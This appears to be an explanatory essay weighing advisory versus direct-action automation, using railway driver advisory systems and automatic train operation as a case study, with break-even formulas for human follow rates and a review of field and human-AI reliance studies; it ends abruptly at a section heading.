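# When should AI systems advise humans, and when should they act directly?

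## The two modes and how railways use them

An automated system can work in one of two modes. In advisory mode, it recommends an action, as a satellite navigation app does, and a person decides whether to take it and carries it out. In direct action, the system carries out its own decision, as a thermostat does, with or without a person supervising. People face this choice wherever they use AI systems, but the two modes are hard to compare fairly because a system that advises and a system that acts usually do different jobs. Railways allow a fairer comparison than most fields. Some trains have equipment that shows the driver how fast to go, others have equipment that sets the speed itself, and both can use the same calculation.

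Suppose a train running at 120 km/h is 12 km from a junction. It will arrive in six minutes, but another train has to cross first, and the junction will not be clear for eight. At that speed, the driver will have to stop at a red signal, wait, and then bring several hundred tonnes back up to speed. If the train averages 90 km/h instead, it will arrive as the junction clears and will not have to stop. In *Real-time Connected Driver Advisory Systems to enhance European railway operations*, Ciáurriz and Diez de Ulzurrun (2025) use a similar example to explain the technology they develop.

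In advisory mode, a driver advisory system (DAS) handles this with an in-cab display that advises on speed, coasting or timekeeping but cannot move or stop the train. The display shows 90. The operator (the person who receives the advice or supervises the system, here the driver) checks the figure against the signals and what they know of the line, then decides whether to ease off the power. If they don't, the train carries on at 120. Under automatic train operation (ATO), which controls traction and braking itself, the on-board computer calculates the same 90 and cuts the power. A driver in the cab can take back control, but the train slows down without their help.

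### What a driver advisory system computes and shows

Timetables normally give a train a little more time than it needs at full speed, and a DAS uses that slack to save energy. If x is the train's position, v(x) its speed there and F(x) the pulling force of its motors, the DAS has to choose the speeds that minimize the traction energy, ∫F(x)dx. The running time, ∫dx/v(x), must equal the time left until the next timing point, and v(x) must never exceed the speed limit at x. The relation between F and v depends on gradients, air resistance and the train's weight. The DAS therefore needs the track geometry, the speed limits, the timetable, the train's characteristics and its current position. Rail Technical Strategy's *Driver Advisory Systems (DAS)* lists these inputs for British systems.

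Michels (2025), in *Quantifying the operational benefits of a railway Driver Advisory System*, describes the usual solutions. A train can run at the maximum speed and then coast (roll with the power off), hold a lower speed throughout, or combine the two by cruising for a while and then coasting. Once the train is late, the objective changes, and the best advice may be to drive as fast as the limits allow.

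The Rail Engineer (2013), a trade magazine, described a system that First Great Western had fitted to its high-speed trains in Britain to advise drivers on speed. The driver enters the journey's code, and about two miles after the start the screen shows an advisory speed, which the driver is free to ignore. This speed is always below the line's limit and seldom changes unless something affects the train's progress. The screen greys out if the driver exceeds the advised speed or brakes for an adverse signal. The program works out a new speed after a small delay, but after a severe one it stops calculating and the screen stays blank. If the signaller sends the train along a different track, the driver is supposed to switch the system off.

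The blank screen is the weakness of a standalone DAS, which works from a timetable loaded in advance and has no information about the other train at the junction or a platform change made ten minutes ago. A connected DAS receives live traffic information from the control centre during the journey. The trade article *Connected Driver Advisory System* gives the example of a late train occupying the platform meant for another. The signalling sends the second train elsewhere, and a connected DAS receives the new route with its different speed limits and recalculates. A networked DAS, the intermediate type, accepts updates over the mobile network, but not continuously, and cannot take other trains into account.

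Connected systems also differ in where they get their updates. A British connected DAS can take them from the national passenger information system, but Rail Technical Strategy points out that it then follows changes to its own train without optimising the area as a whole. Updates can also come from a traffic management system, the software a control centre uses to replan all the trains in its area. These can arrive earlier and match the plan that the signalling will follow. RSSB's *Current and planned work* describes a Great Western Railway trial, on two fleets, of a connected DAS linked to a traffic management system.

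Some advisory displays don't recommend a speed. RouteLint, the connected DAS of the Dutch infrastructure manager ProRail, shows freight drivers whether they are early or late, which route lies ahead and where nearby trains are. It leaves out a speed because ProRail runs the tracks while separate companies run the trains. A recommended speed would count as directing the train, which Michels explains is the train company's responsibility. The Netherlands' main passenger company faces no such restriction, and its tablet tells drivers when to coast, according to *Analysis of energy-efficient train driving applications in real-world operations*. Advisory systems can therefore give drivers explicit instructions, timing information, or a map of the traffic from which they draw their own conclusions.

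A driver advisory system (DAS) has a narrower objective than the driver. Panou, Tzieropoulos and Emery (2013), in *Railway Driver Advisory Systems*, rank the driver's goals as safety first, then the timetable, then energy. A DAS optimises only for the timetable and energy. A driver who disregards its advice because of something on the track is doing the job properly, and any count of ignored advice will include such cases.

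### Signals, train protection and the four grades

Both modes build on an older system for keeping trains apart. Signals divide a line into blocks, and normally only one train may occupy a block at a time. On the Dutch network, green means the driver may run at line speed, yellow means slow to 40 km/h and be ready to stop, and red means stop. Each normal block is at least as long as the braking distance of the worst-braking train, plus a margin for reaction time.

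Signals work only if the driver sees and obeys them, so railways add train protection, equipment that automatically brakes a train when it is about to violate a signal or speed limit. ORR, the British rail regulator, distinguishes a basic system that can apply the brakes at certain places, such as particular signals and buffer stops, from automatic train protection, which also controls speed throughout the journey. The European Train Control System (ETCS) is the second type. The most common Dutch system monitors speed continuously and warns the driver before applying the emergency brakes, but its original version does not supervise speeds below 40 km/h, on the assumption that a driver going that slowly is watching the track ahead.

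Train protection acts directly, but it can only stop the train, which it does without anyone's approval. A manually driven train with a DAS therefore already has one system that only advises the driver and another that can overrule the driver.

Railways use four grades of automation (GoA) to describe how work is divided between people and equipment. The scale comes from urban rail, and the current edition of the international standard there, IEC (2025), still uses it. For main lines, the ERTMS Users Group's *ERTMS/ATO Operational Requirements* (2023) and *ERTMS/ATO Operational Principles* (2023) set out who does what.

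| Grade | Who controls speed | Who watches for people and obstacles on the track | Staff on the train |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoA1 | Driver, with or without a DAS | Driver | Driver |
| GoA2 | ATO | Driver | Driver, who starts automatic driving and can take over |
| GoA3 | ATO | Technical systems | Attendant, who can take over in an emergency |
| GoA4 | ATO | Technical systems | Nobody able to drive |

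A DAS therefore belongs to GoA1, and ATO begins at GoA2. Train protection operates at every grade. Under the specifications, ATO has no safety responsibility. It may drive only where ETCS guarantees safe movement, and ETCS limits its speed. Common European rules for ATO on main lines entered into force in 2023, according to Europe's Rail, the EU's rail research partnership. The ERTMS Users Group regards its requirements for GoA1 and GoA2 as agreed and those for the two higher grades as work in progress. Railmarket's *ProRail begins one-year autonomous freight train testing on Betuweroute* reports that a test team stays in the cab throughout ProRail's freight trial of GoA2 and GoA4.

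The requirements oblige the on-board equipment to calculate the most energy-efficient speed profile at all four grades, but to regulate the train's speed and stop it at stations only from GoA2 upwards. At GoA1 the equipment shows the profile to the driver, who controls the train. Ciáurriz and Diez de Ulzurrun use the ATO communication protocol for their connected DAS, because the two systems exchange similar information. This is about as close as one gets to a single system working in both modes. Comparing the two is still not a controlled experiment, because ATO needs ETCS while a DAS can run on lines with much older signalling, so the trains differ in more than whether the driver or the equipment controls them.

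You can't tell from the grade alone whether the driver is getting advice. The requirements include driver advice in GoA1. The principles, from the same organisation and with the same date, treat GoA1 as a fallback for when ATO is unavailable and leave energy efficiency to the driver. A train may also run at different grades on different parts of a line. If a member of staff starts driving a GoA4 train, it drops to GoA2 or GoA1, depending on whether automatic driving still works.

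### Stages, levels and the trouble with ladders

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed a more general scheme for describing such arrangements in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They split a task into four stages, based on how a person handles information: gathering it, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Designers can set each stage at a different level, from fully manual to fully automatic.

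Applied to trains, the scheme separates systems and functions that the grades group together. RouteLint gathers information and does some of the analysis, then leaves the decision and the action to the driver. A DAS that displays a speed also selects a decision, but the driver still has to accept it. ATO at GoA2 automates all four stages of controlling speed, but none of the stages of responding to a person on the track, because the driver must see, judge and react. The boundary between advisory mode and direct action lies between the third and fourth stages, and automation can reach different stages for different functions of the same train.

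One objection to scales like these is that they present automation as replacing people one step at a time, whatever their inventors intended. Niels Brandenburger of the German Aerospace Center raises it in a paper for ERA, the EU's railway agency, arguing that most such scales treat automation as "a one-way ticket", including the four railway grades, each of which moves more tasks from staff to equipment. Brandenburger expects engineering to take over routine driving, but thinks people will still be needed for the rest (failed train protection, faults that are hard to diagnose, football fans forcing a door). They might work at a remote desk, helping a train that has detected a situation it can't handle. On this view, GoA4 changes where people work and what they do, and a railway could move from GoA2 to GoA4 without going through every step in between.

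In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) argue against placing autonomy on a single scale. They separate self-sufficiency, how well a machine can cope unaided, from self-directedness, how far it may act without outside control. A machine can have much of one and little of the other. The older Dutch train protection system, for example, acts on its own authority but uses little more information than the train's speed and a coded speed step from the track. A connected DAS draws on far more information but cannot act on it, so there is no sensible answer to which of the two is "more autonomous". Bradshaw and colleagues also criticise what other researchers had named the substitution myth, the belief that a machine can take over a person's task without changing the rest of the work.

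In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) had made that argument against the older habit of listing what people do better and what machines do better. They held that automation transforms the work, so counting who does what misses its real effects. Even a modest DAS changes the driver's job rather than just automating part of it. It relieves the driver of a calculation but adds new tasks, which Panou and colleagues list: noticing the advice, interpreting it alongside everything else in the cab, deciding on a response and applying it through the controls.

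Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens themselves wrote that automation changes human activity as well as supplanting it, so the complaint applies more to people who turned the levels into a development plan than to the original model. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that a simplified or elaborated version can meet some of the concerns of one critic, the engineer David Kaber. Jamieson and Skraaning, also replying to Kaber, are less hopeful and point to a "frustrating discrepancy" between what such models predict and what people observe in real life. The stages seem safe enough as a vocabulary for saying which part of which task a machine performs. They have much weaker support as a forecast of how people will perform at a given level, or as a series of steps that every organisation should move up.

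### What carries over to current AI

Most driver advisory systems are optimisation programs rather than learned models. Engineers specify the objective, the physics and the limits, and the program solves for the speed. *A Driver Advisory System Based on Large Language Model for High-Speed Train* (Luo, Xun and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes existing systems as focused on speed curves that save energy and keep trains punctual.

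Their own prototype is an exception. It was prompted by an incident in China in which a driver lost traction shortly before a stretch of overhead line without current, which a train has to cross on its momentum. The on-board mechanic was busy with the fault, the driver missed the moment to accelerate, and the train stopped in the dead section. Luo and colleagues trained a language model on about 10,000 questions and answers from railway law, regulations and technical manuals, and let it look up passages before answering. The training raised the accuracy of its answers by 10% on average. They demonstrated the system on simulated faults. Michels considers such AI-driven systems largely experimental.

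The railway evidence concerns people working with a fairly simple machine, and its findings about the people transfer best to AI systems. A driver with a DAS gets a recommendation in the middle of another task, has goals that aren't built into the program, and has only seconds to decide. Many people who use AI systems at work are in the same position. The organisational lessons also transfer: advice becomes outdated without live data, someone must have the authority to give it, and a separate layer of protection changes the consequences of a mistake.

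The railways' experience with the machines themselves transfers badly to AI systems. When a DAS gives poor advice, the cause is usually traceable, such as an outdated timetable or a train heavier than recorded. Its designers can often identify those conditions beforehand and have the screen go blank when they occur. Similarly, the ATO requirements for GoA1 and GoA2 make the system disengage if the track it encounters does not match its data. A language model, however, can give a fluent but wrong answer even when every input is right. Luo and colleagues found that their model still invented details after the railway training, so they added the lookup. A speed is also easy to compare with a signal or a limit, whereas an expert may need an hour to check a diagnosis or a piece of legal reasoning. And ATO controls one train's movement along a fixed track, with ETCS able to stop it, while an AI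 agent working through a company's computer systems may have a far wider range of actions and no comparable safeguard.

We therefore cannot use how often train drivers follow a display to estimate how often doctors or clerks will follow a language model. Drivers' reasons for following the display or not are a better guide.

### Compliance, override and automation bias

Compliance means doing what the system recommends, whether or not the recommendation is good. A driver who follows advice to slow to 90 for the junction complies even if the other train has been cancelled and the junction is empty. High compliance therefore does not prove that an advisory system is working well. Compliance can also be hard to measure, since a driver who slows because of a yellow signal rather than the advice looks compliant in the speed record. Panou and colleagues warn that drivers may alter settings so that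 compliance appears good without any real improvement in performance. With a display like RouteLint's, which recommends no speed, an observer can see only whether the train ran closer to time.

Overriding the system means declining its recommendation in advisory mode, or stopping or reversing its action under ATO. In advisory mode, a driver can override by doing nothing, since the train keeps its present speed until somebody touches the controls. An inattentive driver therefore ignores the advice. Under ATO, doing nothing lets the system's decision stand, so the driver has to notice a problem and step in before it matters. If the driver is inattentive, the system's actions go unchecked.

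Automation bias is accepting a system's output instead of checking it oneself, even when the output is wrong. Suppose engineers have imposed a temporary limit of 80 km/h on the approach to the junction, but nobody has entered it in the data, so the display still shows 90. One driver remembers the notice about the limit and overrides the display by holding 80. Another stopped reading the notices because the screen had been right every day for a year, and drives at the 90 shown. On earlier days, when the display was right, the two drivers' compliance would have looked the same.

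## Calculate when advice should beat direct action

Suppose there are only two options, such as slowing for the junction or holding speed, and the system picks the right one with probability p. Under direct action, the outcome is right as often as the system is, so the success rate is p. Advice can succeed in two ways. Either the system is right and the person follows it, or the system is wrong and the person declines, which with only two options means choosing correctly. If people follow a share fR of the right advice and a share fW of the wrong advice, advice succeeds with probability

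p·fR + (1−p)(1−fW).

Let p = 0.95, fR = 0.90 and fW = 0.80. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 950 are right. People follow 855 of those and override the other 95. Of the 50 wrong ones, they follow 40 and catch 10. The advised person is right 865 times, or 86.5%, compared with 95% for the system acting alone. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the system should act.

Mistakes seldom cost the same. Leaving the decision to the person prevents 10 wrong acts at the price of 95 needless overrides, so it pays once a wrong act costs more than 9.5 times as much as a needless override. In general, advice is better when

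(1−p)(1−fW) × cost of a wrong act > p(1−fR) × cost of a needless override.

For a train under full train protection, a badly chosen speed wastes a few minutes and some electricity, and so does ignoring a good one. The two mistakes do similar harm, which would favour automatic train operation (ATO). For an AI agent that can send payments, a wrong action might cost hundreds of times more than a needless override.

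*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gave an early criterion of this kind for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It uses each one's miss and false-alarm rates, how bad each type of error is, and how often failures occur. The version above also needs follow rates because it compares the machine with a person who has seen the machine's answer.

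### What moves the answer

The last column of this table gives the break-even ratio, p(1−fR) ÷ [(1−p)(1−fW)]. Advice is better than direct action when the harm from a wrong action, divided by the harm from a needless override, exceeds this ratio.

| p | fR | fW | Advice is right | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 86.5% | 9.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 76.0% | 2 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 89.3% | 49.5 |
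| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 94.1% | 1.9 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 88.0% | 3.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 86.0% | 19 |

Advice becomes harder to justify as the system becomes more accurate. At p = 0.99, people reviewing a thousand recommendations have only 10 errors to catch and could wrongly override any of the 990 correct ones. If an organisation keeps the same approval step while its model improves, people will override more correct recommendations for each error they catch, unless their habits change too.

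Raising fR from 0.90 to 0.98 lowers the ratio of needless overrides to errors caught more than cutting fW from 0.80 to 0.50 does. The first change reduces needless overrides from 95 to 19, while the second increases errors caught from 10 to 25. But telling people to comply more is likely to raise both rates, and if fR rises to 0.98 and fW to 0.96, the ratio returns to 9.5. Advice works better when people can tell good recommendations from bad ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes the loss caused by failing to do this from the loss caused by following recommendations too often or too rarely overall.

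The share of advice people follow doesn't show whether they follow the right advice. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes a system that is right two times in three. If people also follow it two times in three, they may be right every time or only a third of the time, depending on which recommendations they decline. In the worked example, people follow 89.5% of all advice, and their accuracy could be anywhere from 84.5% to 94.5%. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, similarly warn against treating reliance as a measure of decision quality.

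Published follow rates also need to be used with care, since many count only the cases where the person initially disagreed with the advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) calculates acceptance of right and wrong advice this way. If people already agree with 80% of the right advice before seeing it, and accept half of the rest, the published rate would be 50%, but fR is 90%. Another measure, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists as over-reliance, takes the number of right decisions that people changed to wrong ones after advice and divides it by all initial disagreements, including those where the advice was right. This measure changes with the system's accuracy even if people's behaviour doesn't, so it can't be used as fW.

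The system's stated confidence may be a poor guide to p. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) asked six small open models to diagnose why a simulated robot had failed, and the models' confidence did not predict whether they were right. In three of six combinations of model and failure type, moving "cannot be determined" from last to first in the list of answers cut the refusal rate from 78–100% to 0–6%. Larger models may do better, but someone still has to check them against known answers.

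Rare errors are harder to measure. Kaliardos (2022), of the US Federal Aviation Administration, argues in *Enough Fluff* that no general theory predicts what automation can do, and that safety-critical uses face events nobody has thought of. He would rely on tests of specific functions in specific environments. But even 300 trials without an error are compatible with an error rate of about 1%. At the follow rates above, the break-even ratio is 49.5 if the error rate is 1% and about 500 if it is 0.1%, so the trials may not show whether advising or acting is better.

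### Where the formula breaks down

With more than two options, declining wrong advice no longer guarantees a right decision. If the person in the worked example chooses correctly only half the time after declining wrong advice, they prevent five errors rather than ten, and the break-even ratio doubles to 19. When several actions are acceptable, the formula can undervalue advice. A driver who ignores the advised 90 but coasts and reaches the junction at the same moment has overridden the DAS without making the outcome worse. For open-ended work, such as drafting a contract, scoring the quality of the result under each mode makes more sense than counting right and wrong answers.

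Estimating fW instead of measuring it is unreliable when the person and the system tend to err on the same cases. A person who is right 80% of the time unaided will catch 80% of the system's errors only if they are just as reliable on the cases the system gets wrong. If both work from the same incomplete data, the person will catch far fewer. The driver can check the display only with information it lacks, such as the notice about the temporary 80 km/h limit.

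*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) treats this overlap in knowledge as central to whether AI advice helps or harms. It also models people who wrongly treat a recommendation as independent of their own evidence. Alex Moehring, a researcher interviewed by Krass (2025) in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, had found that habit among radiologists using an X-ray tool. It is safest to measure fW on the system's real errors, since errors planted for a test may be easier to spot.

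An average can also hide differences in which mode is better. Suppose the 1,000 recommendations consist of 900 easy ones, with the system right 99% of the time, and 100 hard ones, with the system right 59% of the time. The overall p is still 0.95. With the same follow rates, the break-even ratio is 49.5 for the easy cases and only 0.7 for the hard ones. Advice is therefore better for the hard cases even if all mistakes do equal harm, which is the argument for splitting cases between person and system.

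The formula treats people's skill as fixed. But someone who spends a year approving recommendations gets less practice at working out the answer, and someone whose system acts directly may get almost none. As a result, fW may gradually rise. The loss of skill matters most when the system is unavailable, which the calculation doesn't account for. A railway that expects its drivers to run trains manually when ATO fails should count the cost of keeping them in practice as a drawback of direct action.

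### Time, reversibility, private information and volume

Advice works only if people have time to act on it, because a late response has the same effect as an override. If people respond in time to only half of the recommendations, both follow rates halve, to 0.45 and 0.40, and the break-even ratio rises from 9.5 to 17.4. If nobody can respond in time, advice is no better than having no system. Train protection systems brake automatically for this reason, since they step in when the driver has little or no time left to react.

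People's stated preferences don't follow this reasoning closely. In *Towards Informed Autonomy Design*, Zepf, Stampf and colleagues (2026) asked 126 drivers how much autonomy they wanted for 14 car functions. The drivers wanted less autonomy for functions that they thought put safety, privacy or their social standing at risk, but urgency didn't measurably improve predictions of their preferences. The survey gave no specific situations, which may have made urgency hard to imagine. Preferences are evidence about what people will accept, but the choice between advising and acting also depends on how people perform.

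Reversibility matters because it affects how much harm a wrong act does. If someone can undo the act, the harm is limited to the repair work and any damage that occurs before anyone notices. A wrong database entry is easy to correct the same afternoon but much harder to correct after a month of other work has built on it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends approval for every irreversible action, such as deleting files, sending emails or making purchases. *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for when AI agents should contact people, also requires approval for actions with irreversible effects.

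Human approval is useful only to the extent that it stops errors, so it should not be required in every case. If the approver accepts 99% of the wrong requests, approval prevents one error in a hundred and delays everything else. Overriding the system can also be the irreversible mistake. If a system correctly recommends closing a valve before a tank overflows, a person who declines cannot undo that decision an hour later.

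When the person knows something that the system doesn't, fW should be low in the cases where that knowledge matters. This is a strong reason for advice, but often the system can ask a question and then act, which gets the information without handing over the decision. Pathak and Krishna calculate when asking is worthwhile. In their simulation, a robot receives a penalty of 1 for a repair, 10 more if the repair is wrong, and 3 for asking a question. The person answers correctly 80% of the time, unhelpfully 15% and wrongly 5%. If p now stands for the chance that the robot's own diagnosis is right, the expected penalty is 11 − 10p for acting without asking and 6 − 1.5p for asking, so the robot should ask whenever p is below about 0.59. This threshold rises to 0.82 if the penalty for a question is only 1, and falls to 0.24 if it is 6. If it is 10, the robot should never ask. The models they tested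 asked about equally often whatever the penalty for a question.

Permission may also be something only the person can give, and a system's accuracy cannot replace it. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) presents a framework that weighs staying silent, asking, assisting and acting. It rules out external action when authorisation is unknown, whatever the expected benefit, but the agent may still ask for authorisation.

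The more recommendations people receive, the more time they spend considering them. Suppose each of the 1,000 recommendations takes a minute to consider and each needless override wastes ten minutes of work. People then spend 1,000 minutes considering advice and lose another 950 to needless overrides. For advice to break even, each of the 10 prevented errors has to be worth 195 minutes, or 19.5 needless overrides, about twice the earlier figure.

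The cost per decision also grows when several systems share one person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a procurement manager whose agents each handle a purchase and lack a detail, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. An agent can search old orders for the detail, ask the manager, or carry on with other parts of the job. The manager answers one question at a time, so each question delays the rest. An agent with other work may do well to ask early, since it can do that work while it waits. No ranking that scores each agent's question separately is optimal. A rule that accounted for how pairs of tasks delay each other cut costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules. The model assumes that the manager always answers correctly. A tired person with a long queue may not, in which case more questions would worsen follow rates as well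 as delays.

### The option of an unaided person

The comparison so far assumes that the system stays in use. Suppose instead that it can be switched off, that it recommends interventions, and that declining one leaves things as they are. In the worked example, advice beats direct action once a wrong act does more than 9.5 times as much harm as a needless override. Above about 21 times, switching the system off is better still, because people follow so much of its wrong advice. This upper limit is p·fR ÷ [(1−p)·fW]. If people follow right and wrong advice equally often, the two limits are equal and advice is never the best choice.

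More often, the person would make the decision anyway, so the baseline is how well they decide alone. Advice can make their decisions worse, as it did for the radiologists in Moehring's study when the X-ray tool was uncertain. A trial of an advisory system therefore needs a group that decides without the system and a record of how well the system would have done alone.

### Predicting how a design will perform

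People may follow advice at different rates under different designs, and nobody can test every design on real people. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) proposes measuring one curve and using it to calculate how other designs would perform. The method applies to yes-or-no questions for which a system gives a probability x that the answer is yes. These probabilities must be calibrated, so that when x is 70%, the answer is yes 70% of the time. The curve V(x) is the share of cases that people get right after seeing x. Acting alone, the system picks the likelier answer and is right with probability max{x, 1−x}. The system should decide when V(x) is lower than this probability, and the person should decide when it is higher.

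This is the formula from the start of the section, applied to one level of confidence at a time. When x is above one half, the system recommends "yes" and is right with probability x, so V(x) = x·fR(x) + (1−x)(1−fW(x)). The follow rates may differ at each x, so the formula accounts for unequal cases. Agarwal and colleagues call V a sufficient statistic because, under their main assumption, a designer who knows V needs no other information about people's biases or effort.

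They estimated V with 1,501 online participants, who each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia after seeing a probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants could look things up and were paid more for accuracy. They were right 73.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% for GPT-4o alone, but how they compared depended on the probability GPT-4o gave. When it gave 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it gave less than 33% or more than 69%, they did worse than if they had followed it. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when GPT-4o was certain than when it gave 50%.

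Someone who weighed all the evidence correctly would never do worse than the system, because they could always follow its advice. If costs are equal and the person's time is not counted, direct action is therefore better only when people use advice badly. Here, participants did so mainly because they overrated their own information. They gave the system's probabilities roughly the right weight.

To predict a design's accuracy, Agarwal and colleagues worked out which probabilities people would see and averaged V over them. People who see no assessment know only that 65.4% of the statements are true, so their predicted accuracy is V(0.654), or 67.3%. For cases the system decides itself, the researchers used the system's accuracy instead of V. They then tested five designs on new participants.

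| Design | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Person decides everything unaided | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Person decides everything and sees the system's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Person decides everything and sees one of three rough probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| System decides when confident; person decides the rest unaided | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| System decides when confident; person decides the rest and sees the probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

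The 73.5% in the second row comes from the first stage, so only the other four rows test the predictions. The least accurate prediction, for the unaided person, was off by 1.6 percentage points. Showing people the probability helped considerably when they decided every case, but hardly at all once the system had decided the cases it was sure of.

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, regardless of how it is worded or which cases it summarises. This assumption fails if people and the system find the same cases easy. A displayed 50% might mean that the system gives every case a probability of 50%, or it might be the average of a batch in which the system gives half the cases 100% and the other half 0%. People with exactly the same information as the system would get half the answers right in the first case and all of them right in the second. In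 this experiment, people's unaided judgements correlated only weakly with GPT-4o's, and this slight overlap probably explains the method's error in predicting unaided people's accuracy. Its predictions would be less reliable where people and the system examine the same evidence, such as an X-ray.

Because V describes people, a designer can run the calculation for a new system without recruiting anyone. In August 2026, Agarwal and colleagues did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model at the time, on a sample of 5,000 statements. With web search, the model alone was right 86.4% of the time, and the prediction for people who saw its probabilities and made every decision themselves was 83.0%. On the same statements, GPT-4o alone was right 73.3% of the time, and the prediction for people it advised was 74.1%. Advice was therefore slightly better than direct action with GPT-4o, but more than three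 points worse with the newer model. The best design still gave people 13.9% of the cases, down from 45.5%, but it beat the new model alone by only 0.4 points before rounding. These estimates assume that people respond to a probability from the new model as participants in 2024 responded to one from GPT-4o. If people have since learned to override confident models less often, advice would lose by a smaller margin.

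## Check whether people follow the advice: evidence from train drivers

Train drivers ignore much of the advice they get. In a German field study, they followed about 38% of it, and the true share was probably lower. Trains with an advisory system still tend to use less energy than trains without one. Dutch freight trains with one also ran slightly closer to the timetable.

An organisation therefore has to measure compliance and results separately. A record of who switched the display on is easy to get, but it doesn't show whether anyone looked at it. Counting how often drivers followed its recommendations takes detailed speed data. To calculate separate follow rates for right and wrong advice (fR and fW), someone would also have to judge whether each recommendation was right, which neither the German nor the Dutch researchers did.

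### How much of the advice drivers follow

Schnücker, Salge and Onnasch (2025), in *Exploring the influence of job characteristics on the adoption of driver advisory systems*, gave 16 drivers at a German train company a driver advisory system that ran on their work phones. When the timetable had enough slack, a message appeared for five seconds telling the driver to switch off the power. The message included a reason, such as a delayed train that had to cross, and the phone also read the advice aloud unless the driver had muted it. To comply, the driver moved the control lever to neutral and let the train coast. The researchers left each decision to the driver, who might have information the system lacked, such as that wet leaves on the track would affect braking.

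Over five months, the drivers made 1,049 journeys with the system switched on, totalling 1,594 hours. On average, each driver received 616 recommendations, or about six an hour, and followed 37.56% of them. The standard deviation between drivers was 11.88 percentage points, so even a driver one standard deviation above the average ignored about half.

Conditions were fairly favourable to the system. The drivers had volunteered, and each received €80 for switching it on for at least eight trips a week over at least three weeks and completing two questionnaires. They rated it useful and very easy to use, and said they intended to follow it. But they were free to ignore any message. Compliance may be quite different where drivers must use such a system, as on some American freight railways.

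The 38% also depends on an indirect measurement. The researchers had no record of the control lever, so they inferred what drivers did from the train's speed, which the phone logged every second. A neural network labelled each moment as standing, accelerating, cruising, coasting or braking. The researchers counted advice as followed if the train began coasting within 40 seconds. They checked this method against hand-labelled data from nine journeys with 46 recommendations. It correctly counted all the advice that drivers had followed, but it also wrongly counted 39% of the advice they had not followed.

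Schnücker and colleagues acknowledge that their compliance rates may therefore be too high. If 39% of unfollowed recommendations were counted as followed throughout the study, a driver who never followed any advice would still score 39%, slightly more than the measured average of 37.6%. The error rate comes from only 23 unfollowed recommendations, so it could easily be lower. If it were 20%, the true follow rate would be (0.376 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.20), or 22%. The measured average is thus closer to an upper limit than to a best estimate, though real compliance was not zero, since the hand labels show that drivers followed half of the 46 recommendations.

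Some of the advice that drivers "followed" may also have matched what they were already going to do. The study's control group of 18 drivers without the system only answered questionnaires. Without their speed data, nobody can tell how often drivers would have started coasting at the same place unprompted.

A follow rate this low counts against advice in the break-even calculation. Suppose 95% of the recommendations were right. Drivers would follow 376 of every 1,000. Even if all 376 were right, drivers would decline 574 right recommendations to avoid 50 wrong ones, or about 11.5 right ones for each wrong one. If they followed right and wrong advice equally often, the ratio would be 19 to 1. On these figures, a system that coasted by itself would do better unless a wrong act was many times worse than a missed chance to save energy.

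That conclusion assumes that overriding right advice is a loss, but some drivers may have kept the power on for good reasons, such as slippery rails. The study didn't record drivers' reasons, so we don't know how many of the refusals were like that.

### Which drivers follow it

Schnücker and colleagues asked drivers what they thought of the system and their jobs. They started from the technology acceptance model, a widely used theory from the 1980s. According to this model, people use a technology if they intend to, and they intend to if they find it useful and easy to use.

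The data supported only part of the model. Drivers who found the system more useful followed more of its advice (a correlation of 0.64) and expressed a stronger intention to follow it (0.80). But intention correlated only weakly with how much advice they followed (0.31, not statistically significant), and ease of use correlated even more weakly with it (0.21). An organisation that asks its staff whether they will use an advisory system may therefore learn little about whether they do.

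Compliance was also higher among drivers who saw their work as a complete job with a visible result (0.57), a quality that job design researchers call task identity. Schnücker and colleagues suggest that these drivers may be more aware of the wider benefits of saving energy, such as lower costs for the company. That is plausible, but the questionnaire didn't test it.

With only 16 drivers, all these figures are imprecise. A measured correlation of 0.57 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8, and the weak result for intention doesn't rule out a substantial link. The analyses that combined the predictors are even less reliable. A regression on all of them did not predict compliance significantly. The researchers then used a stepwise procedure, which adds predictors one at a time according to how much they improve the fit. It selected usefulness, task identity and the variety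 of skills the job requires, which together explained 63% of the variation in compliance after adjusting for the number of predictors. With so few drivers and so many candidate predictors, this procedure can easily fit chance patterns. The result for skill variety is particularly hard to interpret, because the paper describes drivers with more varied work as more willing to comply, but the simple correlation was negative (−0.37) and not significant.

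*Enhancing energy-efficiency in railways* (Schnücker, 2025) reports related findings from a German field study with driving data from 16 drivers. Those who liked technology in general were more accepting of the DAS, and those who accepted it more also complied more. Drivers who complied more reacted faster when advice appeared, possibly because they were paying more attention to the phone. If so, some of the messages that other drivers seemed to refuse were ones they never noticed.

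Schnücker and colleagues also wondered whether a system that tells drivers when to coast would make them feel less in control of their work. They found no measurable change in drivers' perceived autonomy, other job characteristics or job satisfaction compared with the control group. They think this may be because use was voluntary. Drivers could keep their autonomy by ignoring the phone, which also limited what the company could gain from the system.

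### Why drivers decline

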